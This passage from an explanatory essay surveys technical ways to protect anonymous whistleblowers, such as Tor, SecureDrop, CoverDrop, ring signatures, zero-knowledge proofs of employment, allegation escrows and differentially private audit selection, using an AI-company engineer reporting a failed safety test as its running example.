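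*A Secure Submission System for Online Whistleblowing Platforms* (Roth, Güldenring and colleagues, 2013) describes sending information from work computers, sometimes from work email accounts, as a frequent mistake among whistleblowers. No network tool can correct this, because software that logs keystrokes captures the report before it is encrypted.

### Tor, and the risk of standing out

Tor is a free network that hides which sites a person visits. The user's software wraps each message in layers of encryption and sends it through three relays, computers run by volunteers around the world. Each relay removes one layer. Only the first relay receives the user's address, and only the last can read the destination.

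However, Tor doesn't normally hide the fact that somebody is using it. The addresses of most relays are public, so an employer can usually spot a connection to one. (Unlisted relays, called bridges, make this harder.)

In December 2013, a Harvard student emailed hoax bomb threats to get out of an exam. He used Tor and a disposable email address, so the emails didn't lead back to him. But he had connected through Harvard's wireless network, and the university could see that he had used Tor in the hours before the threats arrived. This didn't prove that he had sent them, since other people use Tor too, but he confessed when the FBI interviewed him.

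*CoverDrop* (Ahmed-Rengers, Vasile and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar, hypothetical search for the source of a government leak. If the source must be one of 67 civil servants and only one of them has used Tor, that person can expect an "interview without coffee". In Session's *Interview with CoverDrop author Dan*, one of the paper's researchers said that being the only Tor user in a company also raises suspicion, even if nobody can tell whom the person contacted.

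An appearance in the company's Tor log can be strong evidence. Suppose an employer knows that a report came through Tor and has 15 equally likely suspects, including Maya. If the author was certain to appear in the log that day, and only 1% of other staff would, finding Maya there has a likelihood ratio of 100. Her probability rises from about 7% to 88% (100 / (100 + 14)). If she had used Tor at a library instead, the employer would find nobody in the log, or would find an innocent colleague who happened to use Tor that day.

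Tor also offers weaker protection against anyone who can watch both ends of a connection. Roth and colleagues had intelligence agencies in mind, but an employer that runs its own hotline may be able to do so too. If 6 megabytes leave Maya's desk through Tor at 10:02 and a 6-megabyte report reaches the hotline a few seconds later, the company can match them without breaking any encryption.

### Web hotlines, GlobaLeaks and SecureDrop

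An ordinary web hotline is a form on a website run by the employer or an outside firm. GlobaLeaks is free software that companies, public bodies and newsrooms can use to set up their own reporting sites. People submitting reports can reach these sites through an ordinary browser or, if the operator allows it, through Tor, and they get a code for returning to their report. SecureDrop, maintained by the nonprofit Freedom of the Press Foundation, is mainly for contacting journalists, and sources can reach it only through Tor. The Tor Project lists over 60 major newsrooms that use SecureDrop, including The New York Times and The Washington Post.

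The table assumes that the reporter uses a personal device. The network belongs to the employer if the reporter is at work, and to an internet provider if they are at home.

| Channel | What the network can see | What the operator can see |
|---|---|---|
| Web hotline | The site, the time and the amount of data | The report, and the reporter's network address unless the operator discards it |
| GlobaLeaks in an ordinary browser | The same | The report. The software is designed not to log addresses, but other equipment at the operator could |
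| GlobaLeaks through Tor | That the reporter used Tor, when, and the amount of data | The report, but not the reporter's address |
| SecureDrop | The same | The report, but not the reporter's address |

On a work laptop that records the screen, the employer can see everything in all four cases.

If a reporter uses Tor, the hotline operator never receives the reporter's IP address. Otherwise, the reporter has to trust the operator to discard it, as OpenAI says its Integrity Line does. Tor therefore comes much closer to the "verifiably anonymous" process that the Right to Warn signatories wanted, though it only helps people who can use it without being noticed.

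*Designing the next generation of SecureDrop* (Myers, 2025) describes the current system. A source opens the newsroom's SecureDrop page in Tor Browser, which erases its records of the session when it closes. The source then sends a message and any files, and gets a seven-word passphrase for collecting replies. The server encrypts the submission. A journalist downloads it, carries it to a computer that never connects to the internet, and decrypts it there.

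The passphrase is the only thing that connects the source to the conversation. It has seven words, each from a list of about 7,000, so there are 7,000⁷, or roughly 8 × 10²⁶, possible passphrases, compared with 62⁸, or about 2 × 10¹⁴, possible eight-character passwords of random letters and digits.

According to SecureDrop's documentation, the server doesn't record a source's IP address, browser or computer, and it stores only the time of each source's newest message. The main weakness is that messages are encrypted on the server. The Intercept's *Why We Reinstalled SecureDrop* (2017), published after a security flaw came to light, explained that an attacker who took over the server could read messages in its memory before it encrypted them. The attacker still couldn't learn sources' IP addresses.

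SecureDrop is also slow. Journalists told Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues that a message typically took about a day to get through because SecureDrop requires so many manual steps. The researchers also checked 24 news organisations and found that only 12 offered any encrypted way to make contact, and only three of those linked to it from their home page.

### The new SecureDrop protocol

*The SecureDrop Protocol* (Berra, Linker and colleagues, 2026) presents a replacement protocol that encrypts messages on the source's device, so the server never receives the unencrypted text. Newsrooms could then rent a cloud server instead of keeping one in their office, without trusting the cloud company with their sources' messages.

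Signal already encrypts messages this way, but its protocol requires the user's device to store keys and update them as the conversation continues. A SecureDrop source should have nothing on their computer that an investigator could find. The new protocol is therefore stateless for sources, who only need to keep their passphrase between visits.

This makes it difficult to collect replies. Myers goes through several designs:

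1. The server could store each source's keys in encrypted form. But a newsroom's SecureDrop may have only one or two users a day, so a new encrypted file would reveal that a new source had arrived.
2. Sources could download every waiting message and try to decrypt them all, succeeding only with their own. But then anyone could count the messages. An intelligence agency could also save copies and wait for a quantum computer powerful enough to decrypt them.
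3. The server could instead send every visitor the same number of small encrypted "clues", perhaps 500. If a source has a reply waiting, one of the clues will open with their key and tell them how to fetch it. The other clues are useless to them.

The Freedom of the Press Foundation chose to use clues. The server makes new ones for each request, so a visitor can't tell how many messages are waiting or whether the number has changed since yesterday. Myers's figure of 500 is an example, and a version of the Foundation's published code returns 10.

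The new protocol also makes messages deniable. Someone who gets hold of a decrypted message can't use its cryptography to prove to a third party that a particular source wrote it, though they could still point to the writing style or the facts. The encryption combines an established method with a newer one to resist future quantum computers.

Berra and colleagues checked the design with Tamarin, a program that searches a simplified model of the protocol for possible attacks, and with mathematical proofs that relate the protocol's security to that of the encryption methods it uses. These checks are strong evidence that the design is secure, but they can't rule out mistakes in the finished software.

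As of July 2026, the Freedom of the Press Foundation planned to deploy the protocol and expected to begin integrating it that year. One obstacle is that the source's browser would have to run encryption code from the server, and a hacked server could send code that leaks the message. SecureDrop currently asks sources to turn such code off. The Foundation's *SecureDrop looking back at 2025* (2025) describes WEBCAT, a project that would let browsers check the code before running it.

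The benefit to employees would mostly come after somebody hacks or seizes the server. They would still connect through Tor Browser, so an employer could spot them on its network as easily as before.

### Hiding reports among ordinary traffic

Cover traffic is an alternative to Tor that makes reporters less conspicuous. Many people's devices send dummy messages, and a reporter's device sends a real one that looks exactly the same. *Express* (2019), which describes such a messaging system, warns that the system would fail if only journalists and their sources used it.

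In 2013, Roth and colleagues designed an early version, AdLeaks, that would have used web advertising. Each advert contains code that makes the reader's browser encrypt a zero and send it to AdLeaks. A whistleblower's browser replaces the zero with a piece of a document. To cope with the volume, the servers multiply the encrypted messages together, using encryption in which the product decrypts to the sum of the originals. If three browsers send 0, 0 and 57, the product decrypts to 57. If two whistleblowers send 57 and 12 at once, the product decrypts to 69 and both pieces are lost, so the software sends extra pieces to make up for collisions.

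Whistleblowers needed a modified browser, but downloading one would reveal their plans. So the researchers suggested putting the software on the free discs that came with magazines.

CoverDrop solves this by using an app that people already have. Cambridge researchers designed it, and The Guardian built it into its news app in 2025 under the name Secure Messaging. It works as follows, according to Hugenroth, Cutler and colleagues (2025), in *CoverDrop White Paper*:

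1. The reporter opens Secure Messaging from the app's menu, memorises a passphrase and writes a message. The app compresses the text and pads it to 512 bytes, which usually leaves room for over 800 characters.
2. The app encrypts the message for a journalist, then encrypts it again for the CoverNode, a server in The Guardian's own building. It puts the result in a queue of eight messages, in place of a dummy.
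3. Whenever any reader leaves the app, it waits for a random time, averaging about ten minutes, and sends the first two messages in the queue. For almost all readers, both are dummies.
4. The CoverNode removes the outer encryption, throws away the dummies and shuffles the real messages. It publishes them in a batch that always has the same size, adding new dummies to fill it.
5. Journalists' computers download every batch and try to decrypt each message. Only those meant for them will open.
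6. Replies return in batches that every copy of the app downloads. The reporter's copy looks for replies when the reporter enters the passphrase.

A phone's traffic to The Guardian looks the same to an observer whether or not its owner has written a message. An attacker might still send their own messages and try to recognise them as they leave the CoverNode, which could help them isolate someone else's. The CoverNode prevents this by encrypting each outgoing message again.

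The white paper gives sample settings for an app with up to five million daily users. The CoverNode publishes a batch of 500 messages after 500,000 have arrived, or after an hour if at least 100,000 have. Between 0.01% and 0.06% of the incoming messages are real. Hugenroth and colleagues chose these numbers as illustrations and didn't measure them. The Guardian says its app has about one million daily users. If each opens it twice a day, as the white paper assumes, they send four million messages a day, or about 167,000 an hour, enough to publish a batch every hour.

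CoverDrop also protects users whose phones are seized. Every copy of the app creates an encrypted file of the same size and updates the file's timestamp each time the app starts, so the file doesn't show whether the owner has ever sent a message. On phones with a suitable security chip, the passphrase is three words from a list of 7,776, which gives about 470 billion combinations. The chip limits an attacker to roughly one guess a second, so trying them all would take over 14,000 years. Phones without the chip use five words.

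### CoverDrop's limits and its first year

Hugenroth and colleagues state several limits:

- Malware that records the screen can capture the conversation.
- Someone who copies a phone's storage twice can see whether the file changed in between. The design assumes that owners notice when somebody takes their phone, and reset it afterwards.
- The system can't carry documents or photographs.
- Users have to trust The Guardian. Anyone who obtained the CoverNode's keys could work out which phones had sent real messages.

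CoverDrop's last limit is that the source's phone contacts the newspaper directly, whereas SecureDrop hides the source's address from the newspaper. CoverDrop does make the source inconspicuous on their own network, which SecureDrop does not. The Cambridge researchers' original design allowed several news organisations to run CoverNodes in a chain so that no single one could identify a source, but the Guardian's version doesn't do this.

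An employer would also be searching a much smaller group than a million readers. If the company has 15 suspects and 5% of its staff use the Guardian app, on average fewer than one of the 14 innocent suspects has it. A company that knew a story had come through the app, and could see who had the app on a work phone or the office Wi-Fi, would have a strong clue. But it would rarely know that the story had come through the app, and an employee who uses a personal phone on mobile data prevents it from seeing who has the app.

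Installing the app just before a leak could also look suspicious, and some sources apparently do this. Luke Hoyland, who leads The Guardian's investigations developers, thinks many people probably download the app to make contact (Tobitt, 2026, *Guardian source messaging tech bringing in ‘much higher quality’ of tips*).

Hoyland also says that the tips are far better than those from any other platform and have led to front-page stories, many of them in the United States and Australia. The Guardian won't give examples because they might help someone identify a source, so outsiders can't check these claims. There is also no public evidence about how many users have stayed anonymous. As of March 2026, no other newsroom was believed to have adopted the system, although the code is free.

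CoverDrop mainly protects the first contact. Messages can take up to an hour to arrive, so after a few exchanges journalists often move the conversation to Signal or a phone call. They may also ask who the source is to verify the story. The app's advice to sources is "Specifics are critical, such as names, locations and dates". This is sensible for journalism, but an employer can look up such details in its access logs.

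### Why someone always has to be trusted

All these systems require users to trust someone. A web hotline's users trust the operator, Tor's users trust that its relays aren't working together, and CoverDrop's users trust The Guardian. *Anonymous Whistleblowing over Authenticated Channels* (Agrikola, Couteau and Maier, 2022) examines whether a whistleblower could report anonymously without trusting anyone.

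Picture a public chat in which Ana and Ben post under their real names. One of them is a whistleblower who wants readers to be able to extract a secret from the conversation without learning who put it there. The other is chatting innocently and knows nothing about it. A method has to do well on two measures:

- correctness, ε, a lower limit on the probability that readers recover the secret;
- anonymity, δ, where an observer can name the whistleblower with probability at most 1/2 + (1 − δ)/2. If δ is 1, the observer can only guess. If δ is 0, the observer may always be right.

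Agrikola and colleagues prove that no method can bring both measures as close to 1 as cryptographers normally require. This holds for any practical number of messages, for any number of innocent participants, and even if the secret is a single yes-or-no answer.

The reason is fairly intuitive. An observer can replace Ana's last message with random text, check whether the secret still comes out, and then do the same with Ben's. Replacing an innocent person's message makes no difference, because it carried no part of the secret. The whistleblower's messages must matter at some point, since a conversation made entirely of random text contains no secret at all. An observer who works backwards through the chat can therefore detect whose messages matter. (The full proof is harder, because each message may matter only a little.)

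The researchers also found a way to hide the whistleblower from an observer with limited computing power. The whistleblower reveals one bit over c rounds. Readers start with a 50% chance of guessing the bit correctly, and each round adds 1/(2c) until they are certain. With 1,000 rounds, each round adds 0.05 percentage points. Detecting such a small difference takes on the order of c² trials, or about a million in this case.

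A million trials is little work for a modern computer. The method also assumes an ideal way of scrambling a program so that people can run it but learn nothing else from it. The work by Agrikola and colleagues means that a company can't make a hotline anonymous through mathematics alone if every message is public and carries its sender's name. The company has to give staff someone to trust, or divide the trust among several parties so that no single one can expose a reporter. Agrikola and colleagues describe their work as purely theoretical, and it doesn't mean that Tor or CoverDrop is unsafe.

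A small anonymous channel can be enough to leak a large document anonymously. In *How to Bootstrap Anonymous Communication*, Jakobsen and Orlandi (2015) show how a leaker could hide the document among files that many people post publicly under their own names, then use the channel to send the short piece of information needed to recover it. Readers could extract the document without learning which file contained it.

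### Could a company hotline use cover traffic?

A company could have every employee's device send one encrypted message a day to an outside hotline operator. On most days, all of these messages would be dummies. If an employee had something to report, her device would send the report instead of that day's dummy, and her entry in the company's network log would look the same as everyone else's.

This would use very little bandwidth. If 3,000 employees each sent one CoverDrop message of about 800 bytes a day, the daily total would be 2.4 megabytes. An 8,000-character report would take about ten days to send at that size, but the company could raise the size to 10 kilobytes and still use only 30 megabytes a day. Attachments are harder to accommodate, because allowing 5 megabytes per person would mean sending 15 gigabytes a day, nearly all of it meaningless data.

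*Comprehensive Anonymity Trilemma* (Das, Meiser and colleagues) describes a general result that no anonymous network can combine strong anonymity, short delays and low data use. A hotline can accept delays more easily than a chat app because a safety report can usually wait until the next day, though a report of urgent danger would need another route.

Records of which devices were online each day are a more serious problem. If Maya sends ten messages on ten different days and the company learns which days, it can rule out anyone whose device sent nothing on at least one of them. If each device is online on 95% of days, independently of the others, about 1,800 of the 3,000 employees would remain (3,000 × 0.95¹⁰). If each is online on only half of days, about three would remain. The operator can prevent this by holding each message for a random number of days before passing it on.

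Everyone would also have to take part. If the system is voluntary and 20 people install it, the anonymity set is 20, and those 20 may look like the staff most likely to complain.

The biggest weakness is that the employer controls the laptops. It could record Maya's screen as she types, or send her a version of the software modified to mark real messages. Independent auditors could check the published code, but Maya would also need a way to confirm that her laptop was running it. Cover traffic would hide her report from the network team, but not from the monitoring software on her laptop. Insider-risk software could still flag the documents she opened while writing.

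Personal phones would be better, but many employees won't install a reporting app recommended by the employer they would be reporting. An employer could come closest to the Guardian's approach by adding the feature to an app that staff already have on their own phones, perhaps one for payslips, and having an outside body run the server. No company appears to have tried this.

Companies in Europe need more than an anonymous inbox because, as Wechta, Kutyłowski and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond the Anonymous Inbox*, the Whistleblower Directive also requires deadlines, records and limits on who may report. They propose a system that divides trust among several bodies. Blueprint for Free Speech found in *Expanding Anonymous Tipping in Europe* that uncertainty about how reporting procedures fit with data protection law was discouraging organisations from adopting secure online dropboxes.

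### Metadata in attached files

A file sent anonymously can still contain the reporter's name, because most file formats store information that people don't see when they open the file.

| File | What it may contain |
|---|---|
| Word document | The author's name, who last saved it, total editing time, tracked changes and comments |
| PDF | The creation time, the software used, and sometimes an author's name or a unique document number |
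| Photograph | The phone's model, the time and the location |
| Screenshot | The time, often in the file name, and whatever else was on the screen, such as an account name or open tabs |
| Spreadsheet | Hidden sheets, and links to folders that include a username |

If Maya pastes her report into a new Word document on a computer registered in her name, the file may include her name even though the report didn't. Typing the text directly into the reporting form avoids this.

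Some documents can also send a signal when someone opens them. Roth and colleagues warn that a PDF may contain code that does this, so an employee who opens a confidential file at home could reveal their home IP address. Files with access controls may need to contact the employer's server before they open, which creates a log entry with the reader's account and the time. Journalists who use SecureDrop are protected from such signals because they open files on a computer with no internet connection, but that doesn't help an employee who has already opened the file at home.

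Free tools can remove most hidden metadata. Tails, an operating system that leaves no records on the computer, includes one. These tools can't remove identifying details visible on the page, such as printer dots or small changes in wording that distinguish one employee's copy from another's.

Removing metadata can also make a document harder to verify. The creation date of Maya's test results might prove that the company knew about the failure before the launch, and a recipient who sees only a cleaned copy may wonder whether she typed it herself. If enough people knew about the document that mentioning it wouldn't identify her, she could instead give the regulator its title and date and let the regulator demand the original from the company.

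## Proving employment without revealing identity

A regulator that receives a report with no name and no metadata may be unable to tell whether the author has ever worked at the company it describes. Language models can write a plausible fake in seconds, and a competitor or short seller might have a reason to send one. Whether the author is an employee can also determine which rules apply. Barclays' whistleblowing policy, for example, covered only employees.

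Maya could prove that she works at the AI company with a payslip, a photo of her badge or a message from her work account, but all of these name her. Blind, an app where technology workers post anonymously about their employers, checks employment by sending a code to a work email address. Other users never see the address, but *Nozee* (Guo and Chung, 2023) points out that Blind's server does. The code also passes through the employer's mail system, so the company can find out who signed up.

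### A ring signature with five engineers

An ordinary digital signature ties a message to one person, who has a private key and a public key. The private key is a secret number, d. The public key is P = dG, where G is a fixed point on a mathematical curve that everyone uses. Calculating P from d takes a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to calculate d from P on today's computers.

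A ring signature proves that some member of a group signed a message, without showing which one. The cryptographers Rivest, Shamir and Tauman proposed it in the 2001 paper *How to leak a secret*.

Suppose Maya wants to sign as one of five engineers: Ana, Ben, Carl, Dina and herself. Their public keys are P₁ to P₅, and hers is P₅. She also uses a hash function, H, which turns any data into a number that looks random and changes completely if the data changes. In a basic version, she signs like this:

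1. She picks a secret random number, k, and calculates c₁ = H(report, kG).
2. For Ana, she makes up a random number, s₁, and calculates c₂ = H(report, s₁G + c₁P₁).
3. She does the same for Ben, Carl and Dina, which gives her c₃, c₄ and c₅.
4. For herself, she uses her private key to calculate s₅ = k − c₅d₅.
5. She sends the report, the five public keys, c₁, and the numbers s₁ to s₅.

The regulator starts from c₁ and works round the ring, calculating c₂ to c₅ as Maya did. It then does the calculation once more with Maya's numbers. Because of how she chose s₅, the sum s₅G + c₅P₅ equals kG, so the hash is c₁ again and the ring closes. Someone with none of the five private keys couldn't find a number that closes it. Changing a word of the report changes every hash, so the check fails.

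The regulator can't tell where Maya closed the ring, because s₅ looks as random as the four numbers she made up. Any of the five could have produced the same signature. Even someone who later obtained all five private keys couldn't tell who had signed, provided Maya had deleted k. Mercer (2016), in *Privacy on the Blockchain*, calls this property "plausible deniability".

Maya doesn't need the other four to agree, or even to know. This is convenient for her, but Ana, Ben, Carl and Dina become suspects in a report they had nothing to do with.

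The regulator still has to confirm that the five keys belong to employees, and the signature is no evidence that the report is true.

### Schemes that let someone unmask the signer

In a group signature, a group manager enrols the members and can identify who signed. *Concept and Construction of Group Signature with self-proof capacity* (2023) describes a version in which each signature can contain an encrypted copy of the signer's public key, which the group manager can decrypt. Signers can prove authorship by themselves, but members who didn't sign need the group manager's help to prove that they didn't. If the employer were the group manager, it could identify an employee who signed a safety report, and a wrongly suspected colleague would depend on the employer to clear their name.

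Designers include the power to trace reports because they worry about false ones. In *Electronic Reporting Using SM2-Based Ring Signcryption*, Yu, Jie and Li (2025) propose a system for government complaint websites that combines a ring signature with encryption. They argue that malicious reports will multiply if nobody can trace them, but they give no figures.

Their system attaches two extra values to each report: C₁ = rG and C₂ = P + rY. Here r is a random number, P is the reporter's public key, and Y is the public key of a supervision centre. The centre's private key is s, so Y = sG. Anyone who can calculate sC₁ can subtract it from C₂ to get P, and a public list connects P to a name. To prevent one official from doing this alone, the system splits s among several supervisors, and a minimum number of them must cooperate.

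The calculation can also unmask the author of an honest report. If three of five supervisors have to agree, three who dislike an accurate report can identify who wrote it. They may think they are stopping a malicious report, as Staley did at Barclays.

A worse problem with the design is that the centre can decrypt a report only once it knows who signed it. The supervisors would have to identify every reporter before they could judge whether any report was malicious, so in practice the channel is confidential, not anonymous. The centre may not even need the tracing step to identify a reporter. When a user clicks "send", the website requests part of that user's private key from the centre, which could match the request with the report that arrives moments later.

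Yu and colleagues' scheme also lets any member of the ring prove that they did *not* sign. This protects innocent people, but an employer could order all five engineers to provide this proof. Four would succeed, and the signer would have to fail or refuse.

Hotlines have gentler ways to deal with false reports. A linkable ring signature adds a tag that is the same whenever the same person signs for the same group. A hotline that receives ten baseless reports with the same tag could ignore the eleventh without learning whose tag it is. It could also check the allegation, which is usually possible without the reporter's name.

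### Crypto-Book and colleagues who never enrolled

Ring signatures need everyone in the group to have a public key, and most employees don't have one. Asking colleagues to create keys would expose Maya. *Crypto-Book* (Maheswaran, Jackowitz and colleagues, 2014) solves part of this problem by having a set of servers assign keys to existing social network accounts. Anyone can look up the public key for an account, even if its owner has never heard of the system. Maya could therefore form a ring from her own account and those of 99 colleagues.

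Each server holds one share of every private key, and a user must log in to collect all the shares. An attacker would have to compromise every server to reconstruct Maya's key, so one honest server is enough to protect it. The researchers built three applications, including a version of SecureDrop that accepts signed documents.

Collecting the key is risky because a dishonest server could notice that Maya collected hers shortly before a report appeared. So she first uses an anonymity network such as Tor to ask the servers to send invitations to several people, including her. Nobody can tell who made the request, and Maheswaran and colleagues hope that some of the others will accept.

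Someone who never collected a private key can't have signed anything. If a server's log shows that only six of the 100 people in Maya's ring collected theirs, her anonymity set has six members. Crypto-Book lets Maya sign before her colleagues enrol, but they protect her from a dishonest server only if they have collected their keys.

### Proofs from a work email or a login

A newer approach relies on signatures that companies already produce. Most mail servers sign outgoing messages under a standard called DKIM, so recipients can check which domain sent them. Maya could prove she has such a message by forwarding it, but that would reveal her address. A zero-knowledge proof lets her show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

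Londhe, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Generalized Regular Expression Matching for Anonymized Email Verification*, describe a system of this kind, built for a framework called ZK Email. Maya's computer runs a fixed series of checks on the email:

1. It hashes the signed header and verifies the server's signature with the public key that the domain publishes.
2. It checks that the body of the email matches the hash in the header.
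3. It finds the part that Maya wants to reveal, such as "@company.com", and confirms that it comes from the right field.

The computer then produces a short proof that all the checks passed. The regulator receives the proof, the server's public key and the revealed text, but not the email. Londhe and colleagues prove that if two emails would reveal the same text, an observer can't tell which one Maya used, even if the observer wrote both.

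Maya's proof should show that the message went to an address at the company. A company signs its newsletters too, so any customer could produce a proof that reveals only the sender's domain. She may also want to show that the message is recent, because former employees keep old emails. An exact signing time could identify the message, so it would be safer to prove only that the company sent it after a certain date. Microsoft's *Crescent library brings privacy to digital identity systems* describes a similar precaution for digital credentials. The Crescent software can prove that a credential hasn't expired without revealing the expiry date, which might be unique to one person.

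Login tokens work in much the same way. When somebody signs in to a website through Google, the site gets a signed token containing their name and email address. *zkLogin* (2024), which uses such tokens to open blockchain accounts, gives the example of a user who could reveal only the "@nyu.edu" part of her address. Guo and Chung's app, Nozee, used the token that ChatGPT issued when someone logged in with a work address. This would be a poor choice for an OpenAI employee, because their employer issues the token.

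StealthNote is a working app that lets people post anonymously as employees of a company. *StealthNote* (Lisa A., 2025) explains that the app puts a hash of the user's message into a Google sign-in token, so that nobody can attach the proof of employment to a different message. The user's browser makes the proof, which reveals only the hash, the company's domain and Google's public key. However, Google signs the token, so it could record which account asked for which hash. Once the message is public, that record would identify its author. An employer that manages its staff's Google accounts may also be able to see who signed in to StealthNote.

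The published performance figures come from different machines, so they are only roughly comparable. Crescent's phone figures come from *Crescent*, a summary of the system.

| System | What the user needs | Time to sign or make a proof | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto-Book | A social network account | 0.56 seconds for a ring of 100 | 5.6 KB to send |
| Nozee | A ChatGPT login token | 47 seconds | 4.81 GB of memory |
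| ZK Email, smaller proofs | A signed email | 6.9–33 seconds | 805 bytes to send, 0.19 seconds to check |
| ZK Email, faster proofs | A signed email | 3.8–15.1 seconds | 14 KB to send, 1.7–5.8 seconds to check |
| Crescent | A digital credential | About 20 seconds once, then about 1 second each | 593 MB of stored values |

An ordinary laptop can run any of these, so the computing power they need is no longer a good reason for a hotline not to offer them. Maya would still have to send the proof without leaving traces on the network.

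### How a valid proof can expose its author

An employer that issues its staff's keys could keep copies. With the basic ring signature, the employer could use the copies to forge reports but not to identify who had signed one. With a linkable signature, the copies would let it identify the signer. In Yu and colleagues' system, a reporter's tag is the private key multiplied by a point that depends only on the list of members, so an employer with all 3,000 private keys could calculate every employee's tag in seconds and look for the one on the report. Someone who saved the report and later broke the keys with a quantum computer could do the same.

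Email proofs have a similar weakness if a website wants to stop people from posting twice. The website can ask for a tag calculated from the body of the email, but Londhe and colleagues warn that the receiving mail server also has the body and may be able to match the tag to a user. For a work account, that server usually belongs to the employer. The employer can also sign any message, so it could create a fake email and use it to file a bogus report as a member of staff.

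A large ring gives little protection if few of its members could have known what the report reveals. Suppose Maya picks 99 colleagues at random from the other 2,999 employees, but access logs show that only 15 people, including her, knew about the failed test. There is a 62% chance that none of the other 14 is in her ring, in which case the signature and the logs together identify her. She would do better to include all 15, or the whole company. At Crypto-Book's rate, a signature for 3,000 people would be about 170 KB. A company-wide ring would make the proof less persuasive, though, because it would show only that the signer is an employee, while a ring of the 15 would show that she knew about the test.

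The same problem affects login tokens. Guo and Chung note that a token holder is anonymous only among colleagues who got a token from the same server. If 40 people at Maya's company use ChatGPT with a work account, she is anonymous only among those 40.

If Maya signs a second report with a new random ring of 100, only about three other people on average will be in both rings, and after a third report there will probably be nobody else in all three. She should use the same ring each time, but then a linkable tag will connect her reports. This helps a regulator know that they come from the same person, but it also lets an employer that obtains them combine their facts and compare a longer sample of her writing.

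Yu and colleagues describe an earlier type of traceable ring signature that lets each member sign once on a given topic and exposes anyone who signs a second, different message. This rule makes sense for voting, but in safety reporting it could unmask an engineer who wrote back to correct a figure.

None of these methods proves who is at the keyboard. Anyone who has a private key can sign as its owner. A thief with Ben's password could report as an employee, and Ben could lend his credentials to a journalist. Maheswaran and colleagues leave stolen accounts outside the scope of their design. They do let users combine two accounts, such as Facebook and PayPal, so that a thief would need both. Tying a credential to a phone's secure hardware makes it harder to steal or lend, but the phone should be Maya's own.

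### Holding reports until others come forward

An allegation escrow keeps a report sealed until a set number of people have reported the same problem, then releases the reports together. It is meant for people who would speak up if they knew they weren't alone. Several reports are also harder to dismiss than one, and an employer can't easily blame a single person.

Project Callisto applied the idea to sexual misconduct at universities, with a single trusted organisation holding the allegations. According to *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (2018), the project showed that such a system is useful in that setting. Users had to trust that organisation, which could have suffered a break-in or received a court order. Callisto later developed a prototype that used cryptography to divide this trust among multiple parties, but its security analysis was informal and the design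 was vulnerable to two attacks.

Another design, WhoToo, uses the same threshold for every allegation. The computation needed to file a new allegation also grows in proportion to the number already filed. The 2018 paper's own system, SAE, lets each person choose a threshold, so a nervous reporter could wait for four others and a bolder one for just one. SAE also hides the fact that someone has filed.

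Whether a threshold helps depends on how many more people report because of it. Suppose 15 people know about a dangerous test result and each decides independently whether to report it.

| Chance that each person files | At least one report | At least two | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 45% | 18% |
| 30% | 99.5% | 96% | 87% |

If each person has a 10% chance of using an ordinary hotline, there is a 79% chance that the danger will be revealed. An escrow that releases reports only after three people have filed them would cut that to 18% if people were no more willing to use it. If knowing they would not be reporting alone tripled their willingness, the chance would rise to 87%. There seem to be no published figures on how much an escrow would change the way people report safety problems.

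Safety reports are also harder to match than misconduct reports. Two people accusing the same man can both enter his name, but two engineers worried about the same model might describe different tests, and the system might never connect their reports. A company could make matching easier by giving every model and test a reference number.

An escrow must also verify that its users are real and separate people. With a threshold of three, a manager who suspected that Maya had filed could ask two loyal colleagues to enter matching allegations, which would open hers. If one person could file twice, the manager would need only one helper. Proof of employment with a linkable tag would prevent double filing, but it would also introduce the risks that tags bring.

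The threshold does the most harm when only one person knows of a danger. If Maya alone saw the original results before somebody deleted them, any threshold above one would keep her report sealed indefinitely, and she might wrongly believe that she had raised the alarm. An escrow for safety reports could let her set a date for releasing her report even if nobody has joined her. It could also check at the start whether anyone else knows, and refer her to a lawyer or regulator if not.

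## Keeping the reporter hidden once an investigation starts

A regulator that receives Maya's report will probably act on it, and her employer can see those actions. If the regulator opens an audit a week later or asks for one particular file, the company may guess that somebody filed a report, even when the reporting channel has leaked nothing. It may then start looking for that person, as the bank HomeStreet did.

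### What an audit, a request or a question reveals

When a company is audited, it can guess that someone reported, and it can guess when from the audit's date. From a request for documents, it can also guess what the report was about and list who knew, much as it could from the report itself. An exact test date in the request would expose Maya just as it would in her report.

Investigators can also expose a source when they question someone. In 2012, Compliance Week covered a dispute about the SEC's investigation of Pipeline Trading Systems. According to The Wall Street Journal, an SEC lawyer showed a Pipeline executive a notebook about trades, calls and meetings. The executive recognised the handwriting of Peter Earle, a trader and former subordinate, and later told colleagues that Earle was the whistleblower.

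The SEC denied exposing Earle, saying that Pipeline's executives already knew he had approached the agency. It also said that it had obtained notes from six traders and used other traders' notes alongside his. Mixing a source's papers with similar papers from colleagues is a sensible precaution, but it only works if the person being questioned knows that the investigators have both.

### A limit on what the company can learn

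*Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, 2026) treats the audited organisation as the adversary. An auditor receives confidential reports about several organisations and repeatedly chooses one to audit. The organisations see every choice but none of the reports. To be safe, Richter and Kusner still assume that Maya's company knows exactly how the auditor chooses and knows about every report except possibly hers. The company wants to find out whether she filed one.

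An auditor who always picks the most-reported company gives the reporter almost no protection. If there are ten companies and no reports, each has a 10% chance of the next audit. A single report about one company raises its chance to 100%. The auditor therefore has to make some choices at random, so that the audit might have happened without the report.

Let R be the full set of reports including Maya's, R′ the same set without it, and M the auditor's method of choosing. Richter and Kusner require that, for every set A of possible audit sequences,

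Pr[M(R) ∈ A] ≤ Pr[M(R′) ∈ A] + δ

and that the same holds with R and R′ swapped. In words, adding or removing one report can't change the probability of any pattern of audits by more than δ. This is a form of differential privacy.

Now let the company use any rule it likes to guess from the audits whether Maya reported. If she did, the rule answers "yes" with probability t. If she didn't, it wrongly answers "yes" with probability f. The guarantee means that t can't exceed f by more than δ. If the company starts out thinking that a report is as likely as not, its chance of guessing correctly is

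½t + ½(1 − f) = ½ + ½(t − f) ≤ ½ + δ/2

Without seeing the audits, the company would be right half the time, so seeing them improves its accuracy by at most δ/2. With δ = 0.1, its accuracy rises from 50% to at most 55%. The gain is smaller if the company starts with a firmer belief either way. For example, a company that puts the chance of a report at 20% can be right 80% of the time by always guessing "no", and the audits can raise that to at most 82%.

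### Why simple randomisation fails

The obvious way to keep the reporter hidden is randomised response. With probability p, the auditor ignores the reports and picks an organisation at random. Otherwise, it picks the one with the most reports.

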